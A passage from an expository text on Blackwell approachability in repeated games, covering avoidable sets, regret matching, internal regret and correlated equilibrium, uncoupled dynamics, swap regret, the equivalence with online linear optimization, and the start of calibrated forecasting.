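In Blackwell's example, the player chooses Top until time 1/2, which brings $z$ to $(1/2, k)$ for some $k$ between 0 and 1/2. If $k$ is at most 1/4, the player switches to Bottom and $z$ stops there, in the left segment. Otherwise the player keeps choosing Top and $z$ ends in the right segment. Either way $z$ ends in the target set, so $V = 0$.

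The dichotomy can fail if the player receives only a signal about the opponent's action, because even some convex sets are then neither weakly approachable nor weakly excludable. *A differential game on Wasserstein space* shows that the dichotomy still holds for sets that meet a compatibility condition, using a differential game whose state is a probability distribution.

### Avoidable sets

Telgarsky keeps the original, unlimited game but asks less of the opponent. A set $S$ is avoidable if the opponent has a strategy and a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, against every strategy of the player and for every $T$, the average payoff is more than $\varepsilon$ away from $S$ at some round after $T$. The opponent has to push the average away infinitely often but can let it return in between, whereas excluding $S$ requires keeping it away at every round from some point on.

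Telgarsky proves that every closed set is either approachable or avoidable when the minimax theorem holds for every weighted sum of the coordinates, as it does in Blackwell's setup. The opponent can avoid Blackwell's two segments by playing Right when the first coordinate is below 3/4 and Left otherwise. The opponent therefore succeeds under this dichotomy, while the player succeeds under Vieille's. The player does well if the average is checked on a date known in advance, but someone who can choose the date after seeing the average will find it outside the target.

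The proof constructs a strategy for the opponent. Telgarsky removes from $S$ a small ball around every point where the player fails the half-space test by a wide enough margin. The player may fail the test at new points of the smaller set, so he repeats the step with smaller and smaller margins. If part of $S$ is never removed, what remains in the limit satisfies a version of the B-set condition, and $S$ is approachable. Otherwise, nothing is left after finitely many steps, and the removed pieces form nested layers. When the average is in one of these layers, the opponent repeats the mixed action from the failed test there until the average moves to a layer further out. The average eventually leaves $S$, though this may take an enormous number of rounds.

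On Blackwell's left segment, the layers are removed from the top down. At the tip, $(1/2, 1/4)$, the player fails the test in the direction $(-1, 1)$ because an opponent who plays Right puts every payoff on the line where the two coordinates are equal, and the tip lies below that line. Once the tip is removed, the new top of the segment fails in the same way, and so on down to $(1/2, 0)$. The right segment is removed from the bottom up, because an opponent who plays Left holds the second coordinate at 0.

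The minimax theorem is essential here because, when the player has no safe action, it gives the opponent a single mixed action to repeat without knowing the player's next move. When the theorem fails, the scalar targets that are neither approachable nor excludable are not avoidable either.

### Keeping the average inside

The definition of a B-set starts from points outside the set. We can also state it from the inside. Let $e$ be a point of $S$, and let $p$ be an outward normal at $e$, meaning that $e$ is a nearest point of $S$ to $e + p$. Then $S$ is a B-set exactly when

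$$\min_x \max_y\, p \cdot (g(x, y) - e) \le 0$$

for all such $e$ and $p$. At each point of its boundary, the player can stop the payoff from pulling the average outward.

As Soulaimani and colleagues make this precise with a differential game of their own. In continuous time, the average payoff moves toward the current payoff at a speed that falls as $1/t$. If we measure time by $s = \log t$, the slowing disappears and the average $z$ follows

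$$\frac{dz}{ds} = g(x, y) - z.$$

On this clock, the time from 100 to 200 is as long as the time from 1,000 to 2,000. Unlike Vieille's game, this one never ends, so it has no final payoff. The player wants $z$ to stay in $S$ forever, and the opponent wants it to leave.

Pierre Cardaliaguet had already characterized discriminating domains, the sets in which the player can keep such a point if the player can react at once to what the opponent does. For this game, As Soulaimani and colleagues prove that the discriminating domains are exactly the B-sets. The opponent commits first in the condition for a discriminating domain, while the player does in the condition for a B-set, and the two conditions are equivalent, again by the minimax theorem.

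A player who can keep the average inside $S$ can also bring it there from outside. The player picks an imaginary starting point in $S$ and plays as if the average had started there, which keeps the imaginary average in $S$. Both averages move toward the same payoffs, so the difference between them shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. If no payoff vector is longer than $M$, the real average is at most $2M/t$ from $S$. This is faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ rate for play in rounds, where the player has to deal with chance and learns the opponent's action only after choosing their own.

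Numerical methods can test whether a closed target that is not convex is approachable by finding the largest discriminating domain inside it. The target is approachable exactly when this domain is not empty. The domain contains every minimal approachable set within the target, so the player can see which parts are worth steering toward. For Blackwell's two segments, the domain is empty. The computation cannot be fast for every game unless P = NP, since deciding whether even a single point is approachable is NP-hard.

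## Regret as a target set, and correlated equilibrium

It can be hard to determine whether a player can approach a complicated target set, but a player can approach one simple target in every game with finitely many actions. The target is to do about as well as the best fixed action would have done, and it is useful even when the payoff $u(a, b)$ is a single number. A player cannot guarantee any particular payoff because, as Perchet points out, the opponent may be able to hold the payoff at zero whatever the player does.

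### Regret as a vector payoff

The regret for an action $k$ after $n$ rounds is

$$R_n(k) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \big( u(k, b_m) - u(a_m, b_m) \big).$$

This is how much more per round the player would have earned by always playing $k$, if the opponent had made the same moves. Regret therefore doesn't account for how the opponent would have reacted. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more than cooperating against each single move of the opponent, so a player who always defects has no regret. Yet against an opponent who copies the player's previous move, always cooperating would have earned more.

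To use approachability, the player treats the differences $u(k, b) - u(a, b)$, one for each action $k$, as the round's vector payoff. The average payoff is then the list of regrets, and the target is the set of vectors with no positive coordinate. Hart and Mas-Colell (1999), in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, call a strategy that approaches this set "Hannan-consistent", after James Hannan.

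The response condition holds in every such game. If the opponent commits to a mixed action $y$, the player can reply with the action that earns the most against $y$, so no other action would have earned more.

The half-space condition shows what to play. The target has no limit in directions with a negative weight, so we only need weights $\lambda_k$ that are nonnegative, and we can scale them to add up to 1. If the player uses the mixed action $x$ and the opponent plays $b$, the weighted sum of the expected regrets is

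$$\sum_k \lambda_k\, u(k, b) - \sum_j x_j\, u(j, b).$$

With $x = \lambda$, this is zero for every $b$. The safe mixed action is the list of weights itself, so the player doesn't need to solve a linear program or know the payoff table beforehand. Hart and Mas-Colell note that the game may change from round to round, as long as the player learns afterwards what each action would have earned.

### Regret matching

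Projecting a vector onto this target means replacing its positive coordinates with zeros, so the gap consists of the positive regrets. Blackwell's strategy therefore plays each action in proportion to its positive regret:

$$x_{n+1}(k) = \frac{\max(R_n(k), 0)}{\sum_j \max(R_n(j), 0)}.$$

If no regret is positive, the player may choose any action. This rule is called regret matching. Farina (2021) derives it the same way in *Blackwell approachability and regret minimization on simplex domains* and recommends it partly because it has no parameters to tune.

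The example is rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The table lists total regrets and probabilities in the order rock, paper, scissors. Total regrets give the same probabilities as average regrets.

| Round | Total regrets before | Mixed action | Player draws | Opponent | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | Any | Rock | Paper | −1 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1/3, 2/3) | Scissors | Rock | −1 |
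| 3 | (1, 3, 2) | (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) | Paper | Rock | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | Paper | Scissors | −1 |

In round 1, paper would have tied instead of losing and scissors would have won, which gives regrets of 1 and 2. The opponent can predict the player's choice in round 4 and beat it, but this raises the regrets for the other two actions. The totals are then (2, 3, 1), so the player starts mixing again in round 5, with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6).

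We can check the half-space condition in round 2. Against rock, the player's mixed action earns −1/3 on average, so the expected new regrets are (1/3, 4/3, −2/3). Weighted by the old totals (0, 1, 2), they sum to zero. The expected new payoff is always perpendicular to the gap, like the walker's steps in the convergence proof.

The longest possible regret vector in this game has length $\sqrt 5$. Because the target is a cone, the expected distance to it is at most $\sqrt{5/n}$, or about 0.022 after 10,000 rounds, and no regret can exceed that distance. With $A$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound is $\sqrt{(A-1)/n}$. If there are many actions, the player can do better with the exponential weights used earlier for the worst coordinate, which give a bound of order $\sqrt{(\log A)/n}$. The weights are again the probabilities, and the player's own payoffs cancel out, so the probabilities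 depend only on what each action would have earned.

In a zero-sum game, a player without regret earns at least the value of the game in the long run, because the best reply to any mixed action earns at least that much. The player may earn much more. In rock-paper-scissors, if the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper earns 1/4 per round on average. Regret matching therefore earns about 1/4 or more per round in the long run, while the equilibrium strategy, which plays each action with probability 1/3, earns 0.

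### Rules that are too sharp or too blunt

Always choosing the action with the highest regret is the same as replying optimally to the opponent's past frequencies, a rule known as fictitious play. Like any rule that does not randomize, it can fail badly. In the coin-guessing game, an opponent who can predict every guess keeps the player's payoff at 0, while the better of always guessing Left and always guessing Right would have earned at least 1/2 per round.

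Choosing with equal probability among all actions with positive regret can fail too. In the same game, suppose the regrets for Left and Right are 0 and 1 after the first round. From then on, the opponent plays Left if only Right has positive regret, and Right otherwise. The expected new regrets for Left and Right are (1, 0) if only Right has positive regret, (0, 1) if only Left does, and (−1/2, 1/2) if both do. In each case, the first regret plus three times the second is at least 1. Apart from random error, the same holds for the average regrets in the long run, so at least one of them is always about 1/4 or more.

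Hart and Mas-Colell found a large class of rules that work. The weights must change continuously with the regrets and be proportional to the gradient of a smooth function. Whenever some regret is positive, the weighted sum of the current regrets must also be positive. One family of these rules plays each action with probability proportional to its positive regret raised to a power $q > 0$, and regret matching is the case $q = 1$. The two failing rules are the extremes of this family, since $q = 0$ gives equal probabilities and the rule approaches fictitious play as $q$ grows.

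If both players in a zero-sum game use rules from this class, the average payoff converges to the value of the game, and each player's frequencies of play converge to that player's set of optimal mixed actions.

### Replacing one action by another

A player can have low regret against fixed actions and still make an obvious mistake. Suppose the player plays rock against paper, paper against rock, and scissors against paper equally often. The player earns an average of 1/3 per round, and no fixed action would have earned more. Yet the player lost every time they played rock, and would have earned 1 in each of those rounds by playing scissors instead.

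Internal regret measures such mistakes. For each pair of different actions $j$ and $k$, it is the gain from replacing $j$ by $k$ wherever the player used $j$:

$$R_n(j, k) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m \le n:\, a_m = j} \big( u(k, b_m) - u(j, b_m) \big).$$

The regret for always playing $k$ is the sum of $R_n(j, k)$ over all $j$ other than $k$, so a player with no internal regret also has no external regret. With only two actions, the two kinds of regret are the same.

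The player again wants to approach the set of vectors with no positive coordinate, but now there is a coordinate for every pair of actions. The response condition holds for the same reason as before: a player who uses only the best reply to $y$ gains nothing by replacing it. For the half-space condition, take nonnegative weights $\lambda(j, k)$. In the weighted sum of the expected payoffs, the number $u(k, b)$ appears with the coefficient

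$$\sum_{j \ne k} x(j)\, \lambda(j, k) - x(k) \sum_{j \ne k} \lambda(k, j).$$

Suppose probability flows from each action $j$ to each action $k$ at the rate $x(j)\lambda(j, k)$. The coefficient for $k$ is the flow into $k$ minus the flow out. If inflow equals outflow at every action, all the coefficients are zero and $x$ is safe. Such an $x$ always exists, because it is a stationary distribution of a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random between finitely many states.

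Blackwell's strategy uses the positive internal regrets as the weights. After the four rounds in the table, the positive totals are 1 for replacing rock with paper, 2 for rock with scissors, 1 for paper with rock, 1 for scissors with rock and 2 for scissors with paper. The balanced mixed action plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (1/4, 7/12, 1/6). For scissors, for example, the inflow is $1/4 \times 2$ and the outflow is $1/6 \times 3$, both 1/2. Regret matching would have used (1/3, 1/2, 1/6).

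### Correlated equilibrium

Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. A referee draws a list of actions, one for each player, from a probability distribution that everyone knows, and privately tells each player their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when the others obey. Write $\psi(s)$ for the probability of the list $s$, $s_i$ for player $i$'s action in it and $s_{-i}$ for the others' actions. The condition is that, for every player $i$ and every pair of actions $j$ and $k$,

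$$\sum_{s:\, s_i = j} \psi(s)\, \big( u_i(k, s_{-i}) - u_i(s) \big) \le 0.$$

An ordinary equilibrium, also called a Nash equilibrium, is the special case in which the players' actions are independent.

For example, two drivers meet at a crossing. Each cell gives the first driver's payoff and then the second's:

| | Stop | Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Go** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the referee picks each of the three cells without a crash with probability 1/3. A driver told to go knows the other will stop, so obeying earns 7 and stopping earns 6. A driver told to stop knows the other is equally likely to stop or go, so obeying earns 4 on average and going earns 3.5. Neither driver gains by disobeying. Their payoffs add up to 10 on average, which is more than in any Nash equilibrium. The sum is 9 if one driver always goes and the other always stops, and about 9.33 if each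 independently stops with probability 2/3.

### From separate targets to a joint equilibrium

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) uses approachability to show how players can reach correlated equilibria without a referee. If every player in a repeated game treats all the others together as the opponent and approaches their own set of vectors with no internal regret, the frequencies of the players' joint actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria.

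The proof is short. Let $z_n(s)$ be the fraction of the first $n$ rounds in which the players' joint actions were $s$. Grouping equal rounds together turns player $i$'s internal regret into

$$R_n^i(j, k) = \sum_{s:\, s_i = j} z_n(s)\, \big( u_i(k, s_{-i}) - u_i(s) \big).$$

This is the left side of the equilibrium condition, with the observed frequencies $z_n$ in place of $\psi$. The frequencies therefore form a correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has positive internal regret.

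Suppose all the positive regrets go to zero, but $z_n$ is at least some distance $\delta > 0$ from the set of correlated equilibria infinitely often. The possible frequencies form a closed and bounded set, so a subsequence of these $z_n$ converges to a limit, which is also at least $\delta$ away. The regrets depend continuously on the frequencies, so no regret is positive at the limit. The limit is therefore a correlated equilibrium, which is a contradiction.

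Each player pursues a separate target, and the joint frequencies end up where all the targets are met, even though no player aims for an equilibrium. A single player usually cannot combine approachable targets like this, as the midpoint of the matching game showed. It works here because each target is pursued by a different player, whose strategy succeeds whatever the others do. Since all the players could use these strategies at once, the argument also proves that every finite game has a correlated equilibrium.

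Hart and Mas-Colell note that the players do not need a referee because they all see the same history, which can coordinate their actions. The players also don't need to know each other's payoffs, since each can calculate their regrets from their own payoff table and everyone's past actions.

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, consider players with even less information, who know only their own actions and the payoffs they have received, not how many other players there are. Such a player cannot compute regrets but can estimate them, for example by multiplying an action's payoff by ten if the player had chosen it with probability 1/10. With the modified procedure, every limit point of the frequencies is still a correlated equilibrium.

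Like the average payoff in the matching game, the frequencies may never settle at one point. If the two drivers switch between Stop–Go and Go–Stop, with each run ten times as long as the last, neither ever has positive regret, but the frequencies keep swinging between the two Nash equilibria. The theorem also does little to determine how the drivers share the benefits. A driver who always stops for the other earns only 2 per round and still has no regret.

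In their 2000 paper, Hart and Mas-Colell also give a procedure that avoids computing a balanced mixed action. The player normally repeats their last action $j$, but switches to each other action $k$ with probability proportional to the positive part of the regret for replacing $j$ by $k$. Their convergence theorem for this procedure assumes that everyone uses it, whereas the balanced mixed action removes a player's own regret whatever the others do. Under the simpler procedure, the frequencies either converge to a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, or leave the set of correlated equilibria infinitely often. If they stayed in the set from some round on, no regret would be positive, so nobody would switch again.

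### Why the same does not work for Nash equilibrium

Players who ignore one another's payoffs can thus reach the set of correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that no similar general result holds for Nash equilibrium. They call a rule for adjusting play uncoupled if each player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoffs, but not on the others' payoffs.

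The theorem is about deterministic rules that adjust strategies smoothly in continuous time, following a differential equation whose state is the players' current strategies. Every game in the family considered has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and the equilibrium must be stable, meaning that small deviations from it die out exponentially. Hart and Mas-Colell give two games for which no uncoupled rule of this kind converges to the equilibrium throughout a family that includes all small changes to that game's payoffs, though a rule may still converge in some of the family's games.

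One of the two games, which James Jordan introduced, has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses the first action with probability 1/2.

1. A small change to player 3's payoffs moves the equilibrium to $(p, 1/2, 1/2)$, where $p$ is player 1's new probability. Player 1 has to change because player 3 must be indifferent between their two actions.
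2. In the changed game, player 1 must stand still at $(p, 1/2, 1/2)$, since that is its equilibrium.
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so under an uncoupled rule player 1 must also stand still at this point in the original game.
4. This is true for every $p$ near 1/2. Near the original equilibrium, then, nothing pulls player 1 back when only player 1 has moved away from it. By the same argument, nothing pulls back players 2 or 3 either.

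For the differential equation, the matrix that describes small deviations has only zeros on its diagonal. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which here is zero. The eigenvalues therefore can't all have negative real parts, as stability would require.

The proof does not assume that the players are rational or try to improve their payoffs. Earlier impossibility results covered only particular kinds of sensible adjustment, and Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that the missing information was the real obstacle. They suggest, half in jest, a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium concept or in the process that leads to it.

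Uncoupled rules converge to Nash equilibria in some special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where players can infer their opponent's payoffs from their own. The theorem also does not cover players who randomize and remember past rounds. Suppose each player repeats their action if the last two rounds were identical and the action was a best reply in them, and otherwise picks an action at random. If the game has a Nash equilibrium without randomizing, the players will eventually play the same one twice in a row by chance, and then stay there. But this is a blind search, which can take extremely long when there are many players or actions. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies random processes of this sort.

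### Swap regret in larger sets of strategies

The number of internal regrets grows with the square of the number of actions. In a game like poker, where an action is a complete plan for every situation, there are far too many regrets to list. Researchers therefore often describe a strategy as a point $p$ in a convex set $P \subset \mathbb{R}^d$ and the opponent's move as a loss vector $\ell \in \mathbb{R}^d$, so that the player's loss is $\ell \cdot p$.

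Swap regret compares the player's total loss with what it would have been if some function $\phi$ had changed every past strategy $p_t$ into $\phi(p_t)$. Linear swap regret allows only affine functions $\phi(p) = Ap + b$ that map $P$ into itself. If $P$ is the set of mixed actions over a finite set of actions, such a function replaces each action with its own substitute, which may be a mixture of actions.

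*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as approaching a convex set. The vector payoff $\kappa_t$ contains every product of a coordinate of $\ell_t$ with a coordinate of $p_t$, followed by $\ell_t$. The target set $S$ is the convex hull of the vectors the player would get by choosing the best reply $b(\ell)$ to each loss $\ell$. At such a vector no $\phi$ lowers the loss, since $\phi(b(\ell))$ is also in $P$ and cannot do better than $b(\ell)$. The response condition holds by construction, but projecting onto $S$ may be very hard.

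The algorithm avoids the projection with a method that Andrey Bernstein and Nahum Shimkin had developed for general targets. Besides playing $p_t$, the player picks a point $s_t$ of the target set in every round and keeps the running total $U$ of the differences $\kappa_t - s_t$. Each round has the following steps:

1. Solve the scalar zero-sum game in which the payoff vector is weighted by $U$. This gives the player's safe strategy $p_t$, the opponent's safe loss $\ell_t^*$ and the value $V$.
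2. Let $s_t$ be the payoff vector for the loss $\ell_t^*$ and the best reply to it, $b(\ell_t^*)$.
3. Play $p_t$, observe the actual loss $\ell_t$, and add $\kappa_t - s_t$ to $U$.

The choice of $p_t$ guarantees $U \cdot \kappa_t \le V$ whatever the opponent does. The choice of $\ell_t^*$ guarantees $V \le U \cdot s_t$, because the weighted payoff is at least $V$ against every strategy, including $b(\ell_t^*)$. Each new difference therefore satisfies $U \cdot (\kappa_t - s_t) \le 0$. If no payoff vector is longer than $B$, the Pythagorean argument from Blackwell's proof shows that the length of $U$ after $T$ rounds is at most $2B\sqrt T$. The average of the points $s_t$ lies in $S$, so the average payoff is at most $2B/\sqrt T$ from $S$.

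The two methods separate the new payoff from the target with different hyperplanes. Blackwell's hyperplane touches the target set at the point nearest to the average payoff. In the response-based method, $U$ points from the average of the $s_t$ to the average payoff, and the hyperplane consists of the vectors whose weighted sum is $V$. This hyperplane may cut through the target set or miss it, since the method only requires $s_t$ to be on the correct side.

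The matching game shows the difference. Suppose the player chooses 1/2 in the first two rounds while the opponent plays 1 and then 0, and the method picks the diagonal points $s_1 = (1/2, 1/2)$ and $s_2 = (1, 1)$. The average payoff $(1/2, 1/2)$ is on the diagonal, so Blackwell's strategy would allow any action. But the method has $U = (-1/2, -1/2)$, so the payoff in its scalar game is $-(x + y)/2$. The player's safe choice is $x = 1$, the opponent's is $y = 0$, and $V = -1/2$. The next comparison point is $(0, 0)$, whose weighted sum is 0. A hyperplane touching the diagonal in this direction would pass through that point, while the method's hyperplane passes through $(1, 0)$.

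Anagnostides and colleagues bound linear swap regret by multiplying the distance by $T$ and by twice the size of the largest allowed $\phi$. Because this product depends on the coordinates used to describe $P$, they first change the coordinates so that the largest ellipsoid inside the convex hull of $P$ and its mirror image $-P$ becomes a ball of radius 1. Both $B$ and the size of $\phi$ are then at most of order $\sqrt d$, so the total regret is at most of order $d\sqrt T$ if no single loss exceeds 1 in absolute value.

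The only earlier algorithm that was efficient for general convex sets had a bound of order $d^4\sqrt T$. Bringing the regret per round below $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds under the new bound and $d^8/\varepsilon^2$ under the old one. (Anagnostides and colleagues give a more cautious estimate of the saving, a factor of $d^5$ instead of $d^6$.) However, finding the ellipsoid may be slow. Efficient methods exist if $P$ is given by an explicit list of linear inequalities, but not if the player can only ask for the best strategy against a given loss. The player has to find the ellipsoid only once, and this step isn't counted when the algorithm is called efficient.

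No algorithm can improve on regret of order $d\sqrt T$ for all convex sets when $T$ is at least of order $d^4$. The proof uses opponent strategies with two parts. In the first part, the opponent makes one corner of the set after another profitable, so the player must either accept high regret or visit many corners. In the second part, the losses are random, and a function $\phi$ can choose a different reply for each corner the player visits. The more the player's strategy varies, the more such a function can gain in hindsight. General convex sets are strictly harder than ordinary mixed actions over $d$ actions, for which the best known bounds are of order $\sqrt{Td \log d}$.

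## Turning approachability into online optimization and back

Approachability gives the player strategies with low regret. Abernethy and colleagues prove the converse, that any algorithm with low regret can steer an average payoff into any approachable convex set. A player can therefore use one of the many algorithms from online optimization instead of projecting the average payoff onto the target in every round.

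### Online linear optimization

In round $t$ of an online linear optimization problem, the player picks a point $p_t$ from a bounded convex set $P$, then sees a loss vector $\ell_t$ and pays $\ell_t \cdot p_t$. The total regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t \cdot p_t - \min_{p \in P} \sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t \cdot p.$$

A no-regret algorithm makes $\mathrm{Reg}_T / T$ go to zero against every bounded sequence of losses. If $P$ is the set of mixed actions and $\ell_t$ lists the loss from each action, $\mathrm{Reg}_T$ is the same regret against fixed actions as before.

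Martin Zinkevich's online gradient descent is a simple no-regret algorithm. The player takes a step against the latest loss and then returns to the nearest point of $P$:

$$p_{t+1} = \Pi_P(p_t - \eta\, \ell_t).$$

If every point of $P$ is within distance $R$ of the starting point and every loss vector has length at most $G$, the step size $\eta = R/(G\sqrt T)$ guarantees a total regret of at most $RG\sqrt T$.

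### Steering with a no-regret algorithm

Suppose first that the target is a closed convex cone $C$. Let $W$ be the set of all directions $w$ of length at most 1 such that $w \cdot z \le 0$ for every $z$ in $C$. The distance from any vector $z$ to the cone is then

$$\mathrm{dist}(z, C) = \max_{w \in W} w \cdot z.$$

To see this, let $\pi$ be the projection of $z$ onto $C$. For every $w$ in $W$ we have $w \cdot \pi \le 0$, so $w \cdot z \le w \cdot (z - \pi)$, which is at most the length of the gap $z - \pi$. Scaled to length 1, the gap is in $W$ and perpendicular to $\pi$, so it attains the maximum.

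Finding the distance is therefore a linear optimization problem over directions, and the player can leave the choice of direction to a no-regret algorithm. To keep chance out of the argument, let $g_t$ be the expected payoff $g(x_t, b_t)$. Each round has three steps:

1. The algorithm picks a direction $w_t$ from $W$.
2. A half-space oracle turns the direction into a mixed action $x_t$ with $w_t \cdot g(x_t, y) \le 0$ for every $y$. The half-space condition guarantees that there is one.
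3. The player observes $g_t$ and gives the algorithm the loss vector $\ell_t = -g_t$.

Since $\ell_t \cdot w_t = -w_t \cdot g_t$ is never negative, the proof takes one line:

$$T\, \mathrm{dist}(\bar g_T, C) = -\min_{w \in W} \sum_t \ell_t \cdot w \;\le\; \sum_t \ell_t \cdot w_t - \min_{w \in W} \sum_t \ell_t \cdot w = \mathrm{Reg}_T.$$

The distance is at most the average regret. In effect, the algorithm plays the role of Telgarsky's third participant, who receives a reward of $w_t \cdot g_t$ for finding a direction in which the payoff misses the target. The player's safe action keeps this reward at or below zero in every round. Low regret means that no fixed direction would have received much more than the algorithm did, and the average reward of the best fixed direction is exactly the distance to the target.

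With gradient descent starting from $w = 0$, we have $R = 1$, and $G$ is the length $M$ of the longest payoff vector. The distance is then at most $M/\sqrt T$, the same bound as for Blackwell's strategy with a cone. In the matching game, the two strategies can also make the same choices. We can extend the diagonal to the whole line $x = y$, which is a cone, without changing the distance from any point of the square. The directions in $W$ are then multiples of $(1, -1)$, and each gradient step adds a multiple of $x_t - y_t to the coefficient. If the steps are small enough, the coefficient is always proportional to the player's lead, so the player chooses 0 when ahead and 1 when behind, as in Blackwell's strategy.

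### Targets that are not cones

Abernethy and colleagues handle other bounded convex targets by adding a coordinate that always equals 1. The payoff $g$ becomes $(1, g)$, and the new target consists of all nonnegative multiples of vectors $(1, z)$ with $z$ in $S$, which form a cone. This shrinks distances somewhat. For example, if the target is the number 3 and the average is 3.2, the point $(1, 3.2)$ is only about 0.063 from the ray through $(1, 3)$. But if no vector in $S$ is longer than $\|S\|$, the true distance is at most $1 + \|S\|$ times the new one, so

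$$\mathrm{dist}(\bar g_T, S) \le (1 + \|S\|)\, \frac{\mathrm{Reg}_T}{T}.$$

Shimkin avoids the extra coordinate. He uses the earlier formula for the distance to a convex set, the maximum of $w \cdot z - h(w)$ over directions $w$ of length at most 1, where $h(w)$ is the maximum of $w \cdot s$ over points $s$ in $S$. The loss from choosing $w$ in round $t$ is then $h(w) - w \cdot g_t$, which is convex in $w$ but not linear, and gradient descent still works for such losses. The player adds a multiple of $g_t - s_t$ to the current direction, where $s_t$ is a point of $S$ farthest in that direction, and shortens the result to length 1 if it is longer. This requires maximizing $w \cdot s$ over $S$, which can be much easier than projecting onto $S$. The bound on the distance is about $5.7K/\sqrt T$, compared with $K/\sqrt T$ for Blackwell's strategy.

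Blackwell's strategy comes from a simple algorithm, "follow the leader", which always picks the direction that would have done best so far. Here that is the direction of the gap between the average payoff and the target. Follow the leader does not have low regret in general, but Shimkin shows that it does when the target has a smooth boundary. The expected payoffs then approach the target at a rate of order $(\log T)/T$.

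A disc of radius $r$ shows why. The slow rate for general targets comes from sideways steps like the walker's, but when the target is a disc, its nearest point moves sideways too. A sideways push in round $n+1$ therefore adds only about $K^2/(2r(n+1)^2)$ to the distance, and adding up these amounts gives a bound on $n\delta_n$ that grows like $\log n$. With $K = 1$ and $r = 1/4$, the distance after 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.002, instead of 0.01. The advantage disappears as the disc shrinks to a point, and it applies only to expected payoffs, since the player's random draws still add an error of order $1/\sqrt T$.

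### From approachability back to low regret

For the opposite conversion, suppose the player has a method for approaching convex sets and wants low regret on a bounded convex set $P$. Abernethy and colleagues define the vector payoff of a round as

$$(\ell_t \cdot p_t,\; -\ell_t),$$

which has one more coordinate than $\ell_t$. The target consists of all vectors $z$ such that $z \cdot (1, p) \le 0$ for every $p$ in $P$. For the payoff above, this product is $\ell_t \cdot p_t - \ell_t \cdot p$, the regret for not having chosen $p$. A payoff is therefore in the target exactly when no other point would have been cheaper.

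The response condition holds because a player who knows the loss vector can choose the point with the smallest loss, so the target is approachable. The average regret is at most $1 + \|P\|$ times the distance from the average payoff to the target, where $\|P\|$ is the largest norm of any point in $P$.

The earlier regret vector has a separate coordinate for every fixed choice, so for a disc in the plane it would have infinitely many. The payoff vector used here has only three coordinates for the same disc.

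Under both conversions, if the average error in one problem goes to zero, so does the average error in the other, and an error of order $1/\sqrt T$ keeps that order. Each round requires one query to the given algorithm and a small amount of extra work, not counting the half-space oracle. Combining the first conversion with gradient descent gives a new proof that the half-space condition is sufficient for approachability.

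### What a conversion can lose

An upper bound on regret gives an upper bound on distance, but the best possible regret does not determine the best possible distance. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* with a game in which the player has several ordinary actions and one safe action. Each ordinary action has a payoff coordinate that measures how much the player would have saved by moving all the probability placed on ordinary actions to that one. The safe action has no coordinate, and a player who always uses it gets the zero vector every round, so the average payoff never leaves the target set.

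The conversion does not use this easy solution, so the best achievable regret in the converted problem is above zero even though the best achievable distance is zero. The conversion requires an algorithm that chooses directions with low regret against every payoff sequence the game allows, including those produced by mixing the ordinary actions equally. Against such sequences, choosing a direction is as hard as choosing among $d$ actions with unknown losses, where no algorithm can guarantee total regret below the order of $\sqrt{T \log d}$.

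Dann and colleagues also change the game slightly so that no action is perfect, and the ratio between the two rates can still be as large as one likes. This answers a possible objection that the original game is artificial because it has an obviously perfect action. A researcher therefore can't use the optimal regret for the converted problem to determine how fast a player can approach a set.

Dann and colleagues also give a conversion that loses nothing, but it leads to a broader kind of regret. As with swap regret, the player compares each past strategy $p_t$ with $\phi(p_t)$, but $\phi(p_t)$ may lie outside the set of allowed strategies. The average regret can still go to zero if every $\phi$ in the convex set of functions considered leaves some allowed strategy unchanged. That strategy is safe for the half-space corresponding to $\phi$, because replacing it with itself gains nothing.

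Some problems of this wider kind can be rewritten as familiar ones. Suppose there are three actions, whose regrets have weights 1, 2 and 3. We can multiply all losses by 3 and compare the player with someone who moves one third, two thirds or all of the player's probability to the corresponding action. These are allowed strategies, so this is an ordinary problem of replacing past strategies. However, no linear change of variables makes it equivalent to regret against fixed points. Dann and colleagues also construct problems that no linear change of variables turns into either of the standard kinds, and they take this as evidence that approachability can express more than the usual forms of regret.

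### Calibrated forecasts

Abernethy and colleagues used their conversion to speed up calibrated forecasting. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when the forecast is a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast. The forecaster should achieve this even if an opponent chooses the weather.

Perchet notes, crediting David Oakes and Philip Dawid, that no deterministic rule can do so. The opponent can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent, so that every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. A forecaster who randomizes can avoid this if the opponent has to choose the weather before seeing the draw.

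Suppose the possible forecasts are $0, 1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$, and let $\varepsilon = 1/m$. On each day the forecaster picks forecast $i/m$ with probability $x(i)$, and $y$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The vector payoff has one coordinate for each forecast:

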